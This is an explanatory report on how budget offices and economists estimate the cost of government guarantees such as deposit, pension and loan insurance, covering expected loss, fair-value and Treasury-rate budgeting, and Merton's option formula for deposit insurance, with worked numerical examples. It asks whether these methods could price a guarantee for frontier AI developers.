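# Estimating the cost of government insurance guarantees, and whether the methods can price one for frontier AI developers

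## What a government guarantee is and what its cost means

A government guarantee is a promise that, if a stated event happens, the government will pay a loss someone else would otherwise bear. It may protect savers if their bank fails, workers if the company behind their pension collapses, or insurers if a terrorist attack leads to claims. The promise creates a contingent liability, which is an obligation that becomes payable only if an uncertain event occurs. A guarantee may require no payments for many years and then a very large one, so a single year's accounts are a poor guide to its cost.

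Economists, budget offices and insurers have developed several methods of estimating that cost in advance, mostly for programs with some history of losses or some related market price. It is less clear whether those methods could price a guarantee against extreme losses caused by frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. No government appears to offer such a guarantee, and those companies have no record of large claims.

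### A failed bank and the quiet years before it

In November 2026 US regulators closed United Fidelity Bank, a lender based in Evansville, Indiana, with $5.9 billion of assets and $5.4 billion of deposits. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000, found a buyer in First Citizens Bank. *United Fidelity Shut In Biggest Bank Failure in Years* (Percival, 2026) quoted a regulator's assurance that customers would "retain all of their funds". But First Citizens took on the assets only at a discount of $2.6 billion, so somebody still had to bear the loss. The FDIC expected the failure to cost its Deposit Insurance Fund, which banks finance, $1.83 billion (10News, *United Fidelity Bank seized in biggest US bank failure since 2024*), or about 34 cents for every dollar of deposits.

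Deposit insurance seemed to cost nothing in the last quarter of 2025, when no bank failed and the insurance fund grew by $3.7 billion to $153.9 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Quarterly Banking Profile* (2026). FRED's *Failures of all Institutions for the United States and Other Areas*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows no failures in 2005 or 2006, three in 2007, and then 25, 137 and 155 in the next three years. An estimate based only on 2005 and 2006 would have put the cost of deposit insurance at zero.

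Ten years without a payment is weak evidence that a guarantee costs little. Suppose a guarantee has a 5% chance each year of costing $60 billion and otherwise costs nothing. Its average cost is $3 billion a year, but if each year's outcome is independent, the chance of ten years in a row without a payment is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the chance is 1% each year, fifty years without a payment are about as likely.

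This matters in practice because governments often set premiums during quiet years. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting banks' insurance premiums by $4 billion a year, roughly a third (Hill, *FDIC Calls For Narrower Resolution Plans, Assessment Cuts*, 2026). By the time United Fidelity closed, seven banks had failed in 2026, the most in almost a decade, though *United Fidelity Shut in Biggest US Bank Failure in Two Years* (Bloomberg, 2026) notes that they were small compared with the failures of 2023. Whether the remaining $8 billion or so a year would be enough depends on average losses across good and bad years, which can't be determined from a healthy fund balance after a calm stretch.

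Counting everything the government has insured as the cost would be just as wrong. The fund's balance at the end of 2025 was 1.42% of insured deposits, which implies that those deposits totaled about $10.8 trillion. No plausible crisis would leave every bank with worthless assets. In General Accounting Office testimony to Congress, *Budgeting for Federal Insurance Programs*, Irving (1998) made the same objection to treating the roughly $5 trillion of federal insurance then outstanding as a measure of its cost.

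### Explicit and implicit guarantees

Deposit insurance up to $250,000 is an explicit guarantee because a law sets whom it covers and up to what amount. An implicit guarantee is a rescue that markets expect even though no law promises it. After the bank failures of spring 2023, regulators guaranteed all deposits at failed banks, including amounts above the legal limit. Miller (2024), in *How Much Would It Cost to Guarantee Debt for All Publicly Traded*, cites the episode to support a long-held suspicion that the government would ultimately guarantee every deposit.

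Michael Falkenheim, an economist at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, emphasizes legal enforceability in *Fair-Value Budgeting* (2021). He explains that a lender with a federal loan guarantee could sue if the government broke its contract. Retired people have no such contract for their Social Security benefits. If the program's trust funds ran out and current revenues fell short, the law would not permit full benefits. Still, Congress often keeps promises that are not legally enforceable. In 2021 it authorized payments to the multiemployer pension system, whose federal insurance fund was on course to run out of money.

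Estimating the cost of an implicit guarantee also requires estimating the chance that the government will step in. If a $10 billion loss has a 2% chance of occurring and the government would cover it in half of such cases, the average cost is $100 million. The government is also unlikely to collect a premium, because it denies having made a guarantee.

### Expected loss, present value and market risk

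The averages in these examples are expected losses, meaning the average payout over all outcomes, each weighted by its actual probability. When payouts are years away, estimators convert them to a present value, the sum today that is equivalent to the later payments at a chosen interest rate, called the discount rate. For example, $100 due in ten years has a present value of about $68 at a discount rate of 4% a year and about $56 at 6%. CBO's primer on valuing federal loans and loan guarantees describes the gap between Treasury rates and the rates a competitive market would apply as a risk premium, the extra return that investors require for bearing risk.

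Investors do not require extra return for risks they can diversify away. An insurer of thousands of houses in different towns can rely on the fires to average out, but losses from a recession do not average out, because it hits banks, pension funds and borrowers in the same year. CBO's *Measuring the Cost of Government Activities That Involve Financial Risk* defines market risk as the risk that remains even with a well-diversified portfolio and depends solely on the performance of the economy. The argument for counting market risk as a cost is that guarantees enlarge the deficit when the economy is weak and incomes are low, and a dollar lost then hurts people more than a dollar gained in a boom helps them.

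### Insurance against a fall in the market

The size of the charge for market risk is easiest to see in a put option. A put is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, so it pays off when the asset is worth less than the strike. Miller, following work by the economist Robert Merton in the 1970s, values a debt guarantee as a put on the firm's assets. If a bank owes depositors $100, the guarantor pays $14 if the bank's assets are worth $86 and nothing if they are worth $126. A realistic valuation must include many possible asset values, but two are enough to show how the price is derived.

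van Binsbergen, Novy-Marx and Rauh (2014), in *Financial Valuation of PBGC Insurance with Market-Implied Default Probabilities*, a study of federal pension insurance, use a stock market that stands at $100 and will move to either $126 or $86, with equal chance. Its average return is 6%, and its volatility, the standard deviation of its returns, is 20%. The interest rate is zero, so discounting plays no part. A put with a strike of $100 pays nothing after a rise and $14 after a fall, which makes an average payout of $7.

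The price of the put could not stay at $7. A buyer could borrow $44.10, invest $35 of it in the stock market, spend $7 on the put and hold the remaining $2.10 in cash. If the market rises, the shares are worth $35 × 1.26 = $44.10, which repays the loan. If it falls, the shares are worth $30.10 and the put pays $14, and together they again repay the loan. Either way, the buyer keeps the $2.10 without putting in any money or taking any risk. Buyers would repeat this trade, which economists call arbitrage, until the price of the put had risen by $2.10, to $9.10.

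The put's payout differs by $14 between the two outcomes, and the value of $100 of shares differs by $40, so 14/40 of $100, or $35, in shares offsets the put exactly. The same offset keeps the price from going above $9.10. A seller who receives $9.10 for the put can borrow $35 of shares and sell them, and then holds $44.10 in cash. If the shares rise, buying them back costs $44.10 and the put pays nothing. If they fall, buying them back costs $30.10 and the seller pays $14 on the put. The total is $44.10 in both cases, so a seller who charged more than $9.10 would make a riskless profit.

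A shorter route leads to the same price. Let q be the probability of a rise at which the market's average future value equals its present price:

126q + 86(1 − q) = 100, so q = 14/40 = 0.35

The probability of a fall is then 0.65, and the put is worth 0.35 × $0 + 0.65 × $14 = $9.10. These probabilities are risk-neutral, meaning they are adjusted so that discounting expected payoffs at the risk-free rate reproduces market prices. If r is the risk-free rate and u and d are the returns after a rise and a fall, the risk-neutral probability is (r − d)/(u − d) for a rise and (u − r)/(u − d) for a fall.

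The 65% makes more sense as a price than as a forecast, since the actual chance of a fall in the example is 50%. A contract that pays $1 only after a fall costs 65 cents today, and one that pays $1 only after a rise costs 35 cents. The calculation doesn't use the actual probabilities because the market price already reflects them. If investors came to think a fall more likely, they would stop paying $100 for the shares.

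The extra $2.10 is a charge for market risk, and it depends on whether the money is due after the market rises or falls. Two other contracts have the same expected loss of $7 but would sell for less. Insurance that pays $14 on the toss of a coin would sell for about $7, because the toss is unrelated to the market and an insurer could pool many such bets. Insurance that pays $14 after a rise would sell for only 0.35 × $14 = $4.90. The usual rule of thumb that riskier payments deserve a higher discount rate does not hold here. An estimator would have to discount the average payout of $7 at about minus 23% to reach a price of $9.10, which is one reason option models adjust the probabilities instead.

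### Three numbers that all go by the name of cost

Suppose a government sells this insurance for a $5 premium and makes any payout in the following budget year. Officials could then report three different costs.

| Meaning of "cost" | Amount | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid in the budget year | A receipt of $5 in the first year; a payment of $0 or $14 in the second | How much must the government borrow this year? |
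| Expected loss, less the premium | $7 − $5 = $2 | What would such promises cost on average? |
| Market price, less the premium | $9.10 − $5 = $4.10 | How much more would a private insurer charge to take over the promise? |

The government needs cash figures to manage its borrowing, but they make new insurance look profitable. In Irving's example, a program collects $1 million in premiums this year and expects $3 million of losses later. A cash budget records a $1 million reduction in the deficit, while a budget that recognizes the commitment when the government makes it records a net cost of $2 million in present value. Irving called this shortfall the "missing premium", the difference between the premium that expected losses would justify and the premium the government charges.

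The distinction mattered in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many US mortgage lenders became insolvent. Deposit insurance kept showing positive cash flows while losses built up, because the budget recorded no cost until regulators closed an institution and paid its depositors. Irving reported that many analysts thought this gave officials a reason to leave insolvent lenders open, which raised the final cost.

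Expected loss corrects the timing and suits long-range budget projections, because the average effects of all programs add up to roughly the deficits the government will run in the long run. But it does not account for the tendency of bank failures and pension shortfalls to happen in bad economic years. Van Binsbergen and colleagues therefore distinguish a guarantee's average payout from its financial value, which they describe as what a very large insurer might have to be paid to assume the whole liability.

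Analysts disagree about whether a government should count that higher figure. In the example, a government that sold the put for $9.10 would pay out only $7 on average, and over many repetitions it would keep the difference. Some analysts worry, as Falkenheim acknowledges, that including the charge for market risk biases estimates against government programs. But if only averages counted, a government that borrowed $100 at zero interest and bought shares at the market price would appear to gain $6 immediately, although it had merely exchanged cash for something worth the same amount. The disagreement is about whether a government can make market risk disappear. CBO holds that the government passes the risk on to taxpayers and the beneficiaries of its programs. The choice of method can even turn an estimated saving into a cost. For federal loans and loan guarantees to be issued in 2027, CBO's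 *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* gives a saving of $15.3 billion under the official budget rules and a cost of $51.9 billion at market value.

### From a promise to an estimate

An estimator first defines the guarantee's payoff, which specifies what event triggers a payment, what share of the loss the government bears, where its liability stops, and whether it can recover money afterwards. For a simple deposit guarantee, the payoff is any amount by which the bank's assets fall short of its insured deposits. The estimator then chooses between expected loss and market price based on the decision to be made. A treasury forecasting its average deficits needs the expected loss, while a legislature asking how much value it is handing to an industry needs the market price.

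The next step is to choose a model that links events to payments. If the guarantee covers a firm whose shares trade, the model can be an option formula. If nothing comparable trades, it is usually a catastrophe model, a simulation that combines the frequency and severity of possible events to produce a distribution of losses.

The inputs are often the weakest part of a model for estimating a guarantee's cost. Irving used "risk" for cases where the estimator can infer the probabilities, as with human lifespans, and "uncertainty" for cases where the underlying conditions are poorly understood. She placed most federal insurance programs in the second group, partly because the programs and the activities they insure keep changing, so past losses are of little help in predicting future ones.

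Finally, the estimator can compare the result with what happened later. A decade without claims does not refute an estimate of $3 billion a year if such a decade had a 60% chance under the model. Average payouts of $7 also do not refute a price of $9.10, because the price includes compensation for bearing market risk. The estimator can fairly test a market price against what investors charged for similar risks, but testing an estimate of expected loss requires a record long enough to contain some bad years.

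## Choosing between Treasury-rate and fair-value estimates

Until 1992 the US government budgeted for its loans and loan guarantees on a cash basis, which made a loan look far more expensive than a guarantee of the same loan. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* (2025) gives the example of a $100,000 loan that the borrower repays in full over ten years. The old budget would have shown a $100,000 loss in the first year and revenue in later years. If the government had instead guaranteed a bank's loan to the same borrower, the budget would have shown no cost unless the borrower defaulted.

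The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 (FCRA) replaced cash figures with the lifetime cost in present value, which agencies record in the year they disburse the loan. An agency starts with the payments in the loan contract, subtracts expected defaults, adds back expected recoveries, and adjusts for early repayment and fees. It then discounts these cash flows at the yields on Treasury securities of similar maturity, such as two-year Treasury rates for a two-year loan. The law excludes administrative costs. Agencies re-estimate the lifetime cost as borrowers repay or default. Dividing that cost by the amount disbursed gives the subsidy rate, which is negative when the agency projects a saving.

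A fair-value estimate uses the same projected cash flows and adds a charge for market risk. In an example that the Congressional Research Service adapts from CBO, the government lends $100 million and expects repayments, after defaults, of about $35 million, $34 million and $34 million over the next three years. At Treasury rates those repayments are worth $101.6 million, so the loan saves the government $1.6 million. At market rates they are worth $98.7 million, so the loan costs it $1.3 million. Discount rates of roughly 0.7% and 2.2% reproduce these two values, so a difference of about 1.5 percentage points turns the saving into a cost.

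FCRA estimates, which discount at Treasury rates, already account for expected defaults, because agencies subtract them before discounting. They leave out only the extra charge that investors would demand because defaults bunch together in recessions. *Protect Taxpayers from Risky Federal Credit Programs with Fair Value Accounting*, an article from the advocacy group National Taxpayers Union, wrongly claims that estimates at Treasury rates ignore the likelihood that some borrowers won't repay.

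### The estimates for 2027

CBO's estimates for 2027 cover 94 programs, which together would lend $216 billion directly and guarantee $1.7 trillion of private loans. CBO estimates that this $1.9 trillion of credit would save the government $15.3 billion under FCRA, the official method, but cost it $51.9 billion at fair value, which measures the market value of the government's help. The average subsidy rates are −0.8% under FCRA and 2.7% at fair value.

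| Source | FCRA estimate ($ billions) | Fair-value estimate ($ billions) | Gap ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | −12.5 | 3.9 | 16.4 |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | −8.7 | 8.1 | 16.8 |
| Student loans | 3.6 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| All other programs | 2.3 | 26.2 | 23.9 |
| Total | −15.3 | 51.9 | 67.2 |

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies whose government backing was only implicit before 2008, account for about a quarter of the total gap between the two estimates because they guarantee $1.0 trillion of credit in a single year. Their gap per dollar of credit is only about 1.6 cents, compared with 12.6 cents for student loans, which amount to only $80 billion. The Small Business Administration's guarantees for small business investment companies, which put long-term money into small firms, have the widest gap of any program, at 20.8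 cents per dollar. CBO attributes this to the program's high market risk.

Earlier editions show the same pattern, and the official FCRA estimate varied more than the fair-value estimate. For credit issued in 2022, CBO projected an FCRA saving of $40.4 billion and a fair-value cost of $58.6 billion. For 2025, it projected an FCRA cost of $2.4 billion and a fair-value cost of $65.2 billion. In January 2026, CBO (2026) projected an FCRA saving of $12.5 billion and a fair-value cost of $52.6 billion for that year. The comparison is rough because the volume and mix of loans also changed between these years.

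The choice of method also affects how much agencies can lend. Many credit programs depend on annual appropriations, and Falkenheim explains that an agency must charge each loan's estimated subsidy against the money Congress has given it. An appropriation of $10 million supports $500 million of loans at a subsidy rate of 2%, but only $200 million at 5%. At a negative rate, the appropriation sets no limit, though the law that created the program may set one. CBO finds that 45 of the 76 programs that depend on annual appropriations have a zero or negative rate under FCRA, and that 26 of those 45 have a positive cost at fair value.

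### Pricing one guarantee both ways

An estimator can account for market risk in the discount rate or in the expected losses. CBO raises the discount rate for housing and real estate programs. For student, commercial and consumer loans, it scales up the expected losses by a factor it calls the loss multiple and discounts at Treasury rates. CBO defines the loss multiple as a loan's risk premium divided by its loss rate. The loss rate is defaults minus recoveries, as a percentage of the loan balance. If 10% of a loan's balance defaults and the lender recovers 90% of that, the loss rate is 1%.

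Both techniques need a risk premium, and CBO takes it from private markets. Falkenheim and Kiska (2022), in *How CBO Estimates the Market Risk of Federal Credit Programs*, split a corporate bond's yield into the risk-free rate, a liquidity premium for the difficulty of selling the bond quickly, expected default losses, and the market risk premium. For borrowers rated BBB, near the bottom of investment grade, they put the market risk premium at 1.13 percentage points a year and the loss multiple at 5.4, which implies an expected loss of 1.13 ÷ 5.4, or about 0.21% of the balance each year.

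Suppose the government fully guarantees a one-year bank loan of $100,000 to a BBB borrower, and the Treasury rate is 4%. The bank bears no risk, so it charges 4% and is due $104,000 at the end of the year. The government expects to pay 0.21% of the balance, or $210. The FCRA cost is $210 ÷ 1.04 = $202 before any fee.

With market discount rates, the guarantee is worth the difference between the loan's value with the guarantee and its value without it. With the guarantee, the loan is worth $104,000 ÷ 1.04 = $100,000. Without it, the bank could expect $103,790, which investors would discount at 4% plus the 1.13% premium, so the loan is worth $103,790 ÷ 1.0513 = $98,725. The guarantee is therefore worth $1,275.

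With the loss multiple, the charge for market risk is 5.4 × $210 = $1,134. Adding the expected loss of $210 gives $1,344, and discounting that total at the Treasury rate gives $1,292. If the government charges the bank an upfront fee of $500, the results are as follows.

| | FCRA | Fair value, market discount rate | Fair value, loss multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost before the fee | $202 | $1,275 | $1,292 |
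| Cost after a $500 fee | −$298 | $775 | $792 |

CBO's description of the loss multiple is somewhat ambiguous. It describes multiplying projected losses by the factor, which would give only $1,134 here and leave out the expected loss, so the calculation above adds the expected loss back. If the published 5.4 already includes the expected loss, so that a multiple of 1 would mean no charge for market risk, the implied loss rate is about 0.26% and the guarantee costs about $1,330. For this loan, the cost estimates under the two readings differ by about 3%.

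Raising the discount rate and applying a loss multiple give similar answers when the government's loans resemble the private loans behind the data, but the answers diverge when the government's loans have much longer maturities. Raising the discount rate adds a charge for market risk on the whole balance every year, even in years with hardly any expected defaults. The loss multiple ties the charge to the years when losses are likely. CBO considers the loss multiple more accurate for long loans and loans with unusual repayment schedules, but keeps the simpler discount-rate method for mortgages because government and private mortgages have similar terms.

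In Falkenheim and Kiska's figures, the risk premium rises from 0.39 points for AAA borrowers to 1.92 points for those rated below B−, while the loss multiple falls from 11.6 to 2.0. A plausible reason is that very safe borrowers default mainly in severe recessions, so nearly all of their small expected loss comes in years when investors charge the most for bearing it. The official FCRA method therefore understates the market price by the largest proportion where losses linked to the economy are rarest. Its estimate for a AAA guarantee would be less than a tenth of the market price, compared with at least a third for the riskiest group.

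### How reliable the risk charge is

Analysts always have to infer the premium for a government program, because governments mostly lend to people whom private lenders turn away. Falkenheim describes how CBO matches each program to private loans in the same sector with similar maturities and default rates. But investors might charge a small business that needs a federal guarantee more than a company that issues bonds, even if both are equally likely to default. For mortgages that the Federal Housing Administration insures, CBO starts with the premiums that private mortgage insurers charge. It raises them because private insurers cover only part of a loss, then subtracts administrative costs and expected defaults.

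Separating market risk from illiquidity is also difficult, especially in a crisis. Falkenheim notes that at the worst point of the 2007–2009 crisis, securities backed by student loans with a 97% government guarantee traded at 80 cents on the dollar. Defaults could have cost holders only a few cents, so most of the discount must have reflected how hard the securities were to sell. A government that can hold loans for decades may not need to charge for illiquidity, and CBO subtracts an estimate of that charge. CBO also uses long-run averages, so a bond-market panic does not suddenly double the estimated cost of government programs.

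CBO's tests of its own assumptions suggest that moderate errors would not close the gap between the FCRA and fair-value estimates. When CBO raised or lowered the loss multiples for commercial loans by 0.5, the fair-value cost of those programs ranged from $15.4 billion to $22.5 billion, compared with an FCRA cost of $0.2 billion. But 0.5 is a step CBO chose and doesn't measure how wrong the multiples might be, and nobody can observe the private price of a loan that no private lender would make.

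Some fair-value estimates look suspicious. One federal program's loans to graduate students on fixed repayment plans have a fair-value subsidy rate of −15.1%, which suggests that a private lender could profit from offering the same loans. CBO's possible explanations are that high start-up costs keep private lenders out, that the government can collect from delinquent borrowers in ways private lenders can't, and that the estimated risk premium is too low. Falkenheim suggests selling some federal loans, or buying private reinsurance for some guarantees, to find out what the market would charge.

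### The dispute over market risk

Government bodies disagree about which method belongs in the budget. Brookings (2015) reports that CBO favors fair value, while the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prefers FCRA's Treasury-rate method. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which appears in Irving under its former name, the General Accounting Office, also defends the Treasury-rate method.

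GAO and other critics of fair value object that the government never pays the risk charge in cash. If it issued thousands of guarantees like the one above, it would collect $500 on each and pay out $210 on average. It would never pay the other $1,134, so adding that amount to projected spending would make future deficits look larger than the borrowing they require. Falkenheim accepts that this is an accounting problem and proposes reversing the charge in the part of the budget that already reconciles deficits with debt. The objection is persuasive for debt forecasts, but it doesn't settle how Congress should compare a guarantee with a grant. A $100 grant costs $100 in good years and bad, while taxpayers pay for a guarantee with the same average cost mostly in bad years.

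Critics of fair value also argue that the government's true cost of funds is the Treasury rate, because that is what it pays to borrow. Defenders reply that investors accept a low rate from the government because it can tax, so taxpayers bear any losses on how the money is used.

OMB has accepted this reasoning for investments in shares. When Congress allowed a railroad retirement fund to buy shares, OMB's 2003 budget projected the fund's returns at a Treasury rate, although shares earn more on average. Falkenheim writes that OMB did this to avoid "the appearance that the budget would be expected to benefit" from buying private assets. OMB and CBO took the same view of proposals for private Social Security accounts in 2005 and 2006. It is hard to see why average returns should be adjusted for risk on shares but not on risky loans.

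A deeper argument for Treasury rates is that a government can spread a loss over so many people that the risk hardly matters to any of them. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind set it out formally in 1970. Suppose n taxpayers share an uncertain loss equally, and the variance of the whole loss is σ². Each person's share has a variance of σ²/n². For small gambles, the amount a person would pay to avoid the risk is about a/2 times the variance, where a measures aversion to risk. Summing over everyone gives:

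total cost of risk = n × (a/2) × σ²/n² = aσ²/2n

As the number of taxpayers grows, this total approaches zero, and the government should then care only about the expected loss.

The result holds only if the loss is unrelated to taxpayers' other income. If the loss tends to arrive when incomes are low, each person bears an additional cost of about ac/n, where c measures how strongly the loss and a typical person's income move in opposite directions. Across n people, this additional cost totals about ac, regardless of n. Sharing a loss among 150 million people instead of 1.5 million cuts the total cost of bearing an unrelated risk by 99%, but it does not reduce the additional cost.

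Arrow and Lind's argument that the cost of risk shrinks as more taxpayers share it does little to defend FCRA estimates where they differ from fair-value estimates. When a loss is unrelated to the economy, investors can diversify too, so fair value adds little to the expected loss and the two methods roughly agree. They differ on losses such as bank failures and business defaults, which are more common in recessions, and sharing those losses among more taxpayers does not shrink the cost of the risk.

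Critics of fair-value estimates can make a better case by arguing that market prices reflect the preferences of people who trade, while taxpayers also include people with no savings to invest and people not yet born. Falkenheim (2021), in *Governmental Risk Taking Under Market Imperfections*, models a government that acts as an intermediary between these groups. If the government can spread a bad decade's losses across generations in a way no private contract could, the market price may overstate the cost of the risk to society. That would be a reason to use a different risk charge, but not necessarily a charge of zero, because the people who cannot invest may also be the ones a recession hurts most.

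Some critics also worry that adding a risk charge only to credit programs could bias decisions against them. Unemployment insurance costs more in recessions and tax revenue falls, yet the budget uses average projections for both. Falkenheim answers that a loan guarantee, unlike most benefits, is an enforceable contract. This justifies pricing a guarantee when the government commits to it, but the bias remains if Congress is choosing between a guarantee and a benefit program that is just as sensitive to recessions.

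One clear practical advantage of FCRA is that analysts can compare its projections with actual cash flows and correct their errors. Falkenheim concedes that errors in the fair-value risk charge are harder to detect.

### The rules in Congress

For years Congress has debated switching to fair-value estimates but has not done so. In April 2014 the House voted 230 to 165 for a bill to adopt them, but the Senate did not act. The Fair-Value Accounting and Budget Act, introduced in February 2025, would keep the FCRA estimates and require CBO to supply fair-value ones alongside them. According to Congress.wiki (2025), a site that summarizes bills, it would also require the leaders of the budget committees to use the fair-value estimates when checking whether legislation complies with budget rules. The tracker CongressDocket's *Fair-Value Accounting and Budget Act* (2025) shows no action after the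 bill went to committee the day it was introduced. In its report on 2027, CBO still describes FCRA as the standard measure for federal credit.

There are a few exceptions. Congress required an adjustment for market risk when the government bought financial assets during the 2008 crisis, and it requires one for certain contributions to the International Monetary Fund. CBO also uses fair value for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in its regular budget projections because it regards them as part of the government. OMB treats them as private companies and generally shows only the cash they exchange with the Treasury.

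### Insurance outside the credit rules

Most federal insurance, including pension insurance, falls outside FCRA, and the government budgets for it on a cash basis. The law defines a loan guarantee as a pledge to pay principal or interest that a borrower owes to a private lender. If a company goes bankrupt, the government might have to repay a bank loan it had guaranteed and take over pensions it had insured. The budget would have recorded the expected cost of the loan guarantee years earlier, when the bank made the loan, but would record the pension costs only as the government paid them.

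Cash budgeting can make a guarantee that loses money look like a saving, because Congress usually judges legislation by its effects over ten years. Suppose a bill extends pension insurance to a new group of companies. The government collects $30 million a year in premiums for ten years, then expects to pay $60 million a year in benefits for the next twenty. The cash budget shows a saving of $300 million over the ten-year window. At a discount rate of 4%, however, the premiums have a present value of about $243 million and the benefits about $551 million, for a net cost of about $308 million.

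Extending FCRA's method to insurance would correct the timing but leave out market risk. A private insurer would charge for that risk, so it would demand more than $308 million, on top of the premiums, to take over the guarantee. Falkenheim expects fair value to substantially change the estimated cost of such insurance.

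## Valuing deposit insurance as a put option

There is no market price for taking over the government's deposit insurance. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed how to calculate one from the value of a bank's assets, the amount of its deposits, the volatility of the assets, and the time until the insurer next examines the bank.

### Deriving the formula

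Suppose a bank has assets worth V and owes D to insured depositors. The insurer audits the bank after T years and closes it that day if its assets no longer cover its deposits. Depositors face no risk, so they accept the risk-free rate r, and by the audit date the bank owes them De^(rT). If the assets are then worth V_T, the insurer pays:

max(0, De^(rT) − V_T)

This is the payoff of a put on the bank's assets, with the deposits as the strike.

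The stock market in the earlier example could make only one move, up or down. Merton used the option formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, which assumes that the asset's value changes continuously, as if in a huge number of tiny percentage steps. Percentage changes multiply, so their logarithms add, and the sum of many small independent steps follows a normal distribution. The asset value therefore has a lognormal distribution. An investor can still hedge the put at every step, so its price is the average payoff under risk-neutral probabilities, discounted at r. Under those probabilities, the logarithm of V_T/V has mean (r − σ²/2)T and standard deviation σ√T, where σ is the volatility of the assets.

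When the assets fall short, the insurer pays the depositors in full and takes over whatever assets remain. The cost of the guarantee, G, is the present value of those payments minus the present value of those assets:

G = D × Φ(−d2) − V × Φ(−d1)

d1 = [ln(V/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T)

d2 = d1 − σ√T

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ(−d2) is the risk-neutral probability of a shortfall. Dividing by D gives the cost per dollar of deposits, Φ(−d2) − (V/D) × Φ(−d1). The interest rate cancels because deposits grow at the rate the insurer uses for discounting.

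Take a bank with assets of $105, insured deposits of $100 and an audit in one year.

| | 5% asset volatility | 10% asset volatility |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1.001 | 0.538 |
| d2 | 0.951 | 0.438 |
| Risk-neutral probability of a shortfall, Φ(−d2) | 17.1% | 33.1% |
| Value of payments to depositors | $17.09 | $33.07 |
| Value of assets taken over | $16.64 | $31.01 |
| Cost of the guarantee | $0.45 | $2.06 |

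Doubling the volatility makes the guarantee 4.6 times as expensive. The probability of a shortfall roughly doubles, from 17.1% to 33.1%, and the average shortfall, when there is one, rises from $2.62 to $6.24. Both increase because of the bank's $5 cushion. At 5% volatility, the assets must fall by almost one standard deviation before the insurer loses anything, while at 10% a fall of half a standard deviation is enough. Without a cushion, doubling the volatility only doubles the cost, and with a larger cushion the cost rises by a much larger factor.

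| Assets per $100 of deposits | Cost at 5% volatility | Cost at 10% volatility | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1.99 | $3.99 | 2.0 |
| $105 | $0.45 | $2.06 | 4.6 |
| $110 | $0.06 | $0.95 | 17 |

If the bank's assets earn an average of one percentage point a year more than Treasury securities, the actual chance of a shortfall is about 12.5%, compared with a risk-neutral probability of 17.1%. The expected loss, discounted at the Treasury rate, is then about $0.30, and the rest of the $0.45 is the charge for market risk.

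### What the formula assumes

In Merton's model, the insurer audits the bank only once. If the assets fall to $98 in June and recover to $101 by the December audit, the insurer pays nothing. If they are worth $98 at the audit, the insurer closes the bank immediately and loses $2.

The lognormal distribution is assumed for convenience, and it can make the estimated value of a guarantee too low or too high. McCulloch (1978), in *Interest Rate Risk and Capital Adequacy for Traditional Banks and Financial Intermediaries*, objected that it makes large, sudden losses far too rare. But banks mostly own loans, which never repay more than principal and interest. Ritchken, Thomson and Popova (1995), in *The Changing Role of Banks and the Changing Value of Deposit Guarantees*, warn that ignoring this ceiling may exaggerate what a bank gains by taking risks, and so overstate the value of the guarantee.

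The formula also leaves out creditors other than insured depositors. Suppose the example bank's $100 of debt consists of $80 of insured deposits and $20 of other borrowing. If all creditors rank equally, the insurer bears 80% of any shortfall, and at 5% volatility its guarantee costs $0.36. If insured deposits rank first, the assets must lose almost a quarter of their value before the insurer pays anything, so the guarantee costs practically nothing. A 1993 US law put depositors ahead of general creditors. Creditors who hold collateral still come first, however, so a bank that pledges more of its assets leaves less for the insurer.

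### Inferring a bank's assets from its shares

Nobody can observe the market value or the volatility of a bank's assets, since most loans don't trade. Ronn and Verma (1986), in *Pricing Risk-Adjusted Deposit Insurance*, inferred both from the bank's shares. Shareholders keep whatever the assets are worth beyond the debt, and they can walk away if the assets are worth less. Their shares therefore amount to a call option, the right to buy the assets by paying off the debt. If B is the bank's total debt and the bank pays no dividends, two equations link the shares to the assets:

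E = V × Φ(x1) − ρB × Φ(x2)

σ_E = σ × V × Φ(x1) / E

E is the market value of all the shares, and σ_E is their volatility. The terms x1 and x2 are the same as d1 and d2, except that ρB replaces D. The factor ρ equals 1 if regulators close a bank as soon as an audit finds it insolvent. The two equations have two unknowns, V and σ, which a computer can find by trial and error.

Suppose the example bank's shares are worth $5.45 and have a volatility of 81%. If ρ is 1, the only solution is assets worth $105 with a volatility of 5%. The shares are much more volatile than the assets because a small percentage change in the $105 of assets is a large percentage change in the owners' stake of about $5.

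A simpler method can greatly underestimate the cost for a bank like this one. *The Fair Value of the Federal Deposit Insurance Guarantee* (Ruud 2007), a CBO working paper, estimates assets by adding the market value of the shares to the book value of the debt, and asset volatility by multiplying share volatility by the ratio of equity to assets. For the example bank, this gives assets of $105.45, a volatility of 4.2% and a cost of $0.21, less than half the correct figure. Ruud considers the shortcut reasonable only for banks far from insolvency, and none of the banks in that study was undercapitalized.

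Ronn and Verma set ρ at 0.97, so that regulators would close a bank only when its assets fell below 97% of its debts. If assets were between 97% and 100% of debts, the insurer would inject enough capital to make the bank solvent again. Investors who expect this pay more for the shares, so a given share price implies a lower asset value. With ρ at 0.97, the same $5.45 of shares with 81% volatility implies assets of about $102, and the guarantee costs about $1.20 instead of $0.45. Maude and Perraudin (1995) point out in *Pricing Deposit Insurance in the United Kingdom* that the true value of ρ is difficult or impossible to observe.

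### Fair premiums against the flat rate

Before a 1991 reform, US banks all paid the same premium, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts at 8.33 cents per $100 of domestic deposits. Under Merton's formula, that premium is fair for a bank with 5% asset volatility and an annual audit if its assets are about $109 per $100 of deposits. If its assets are $105, the fair premium is 45 cents.

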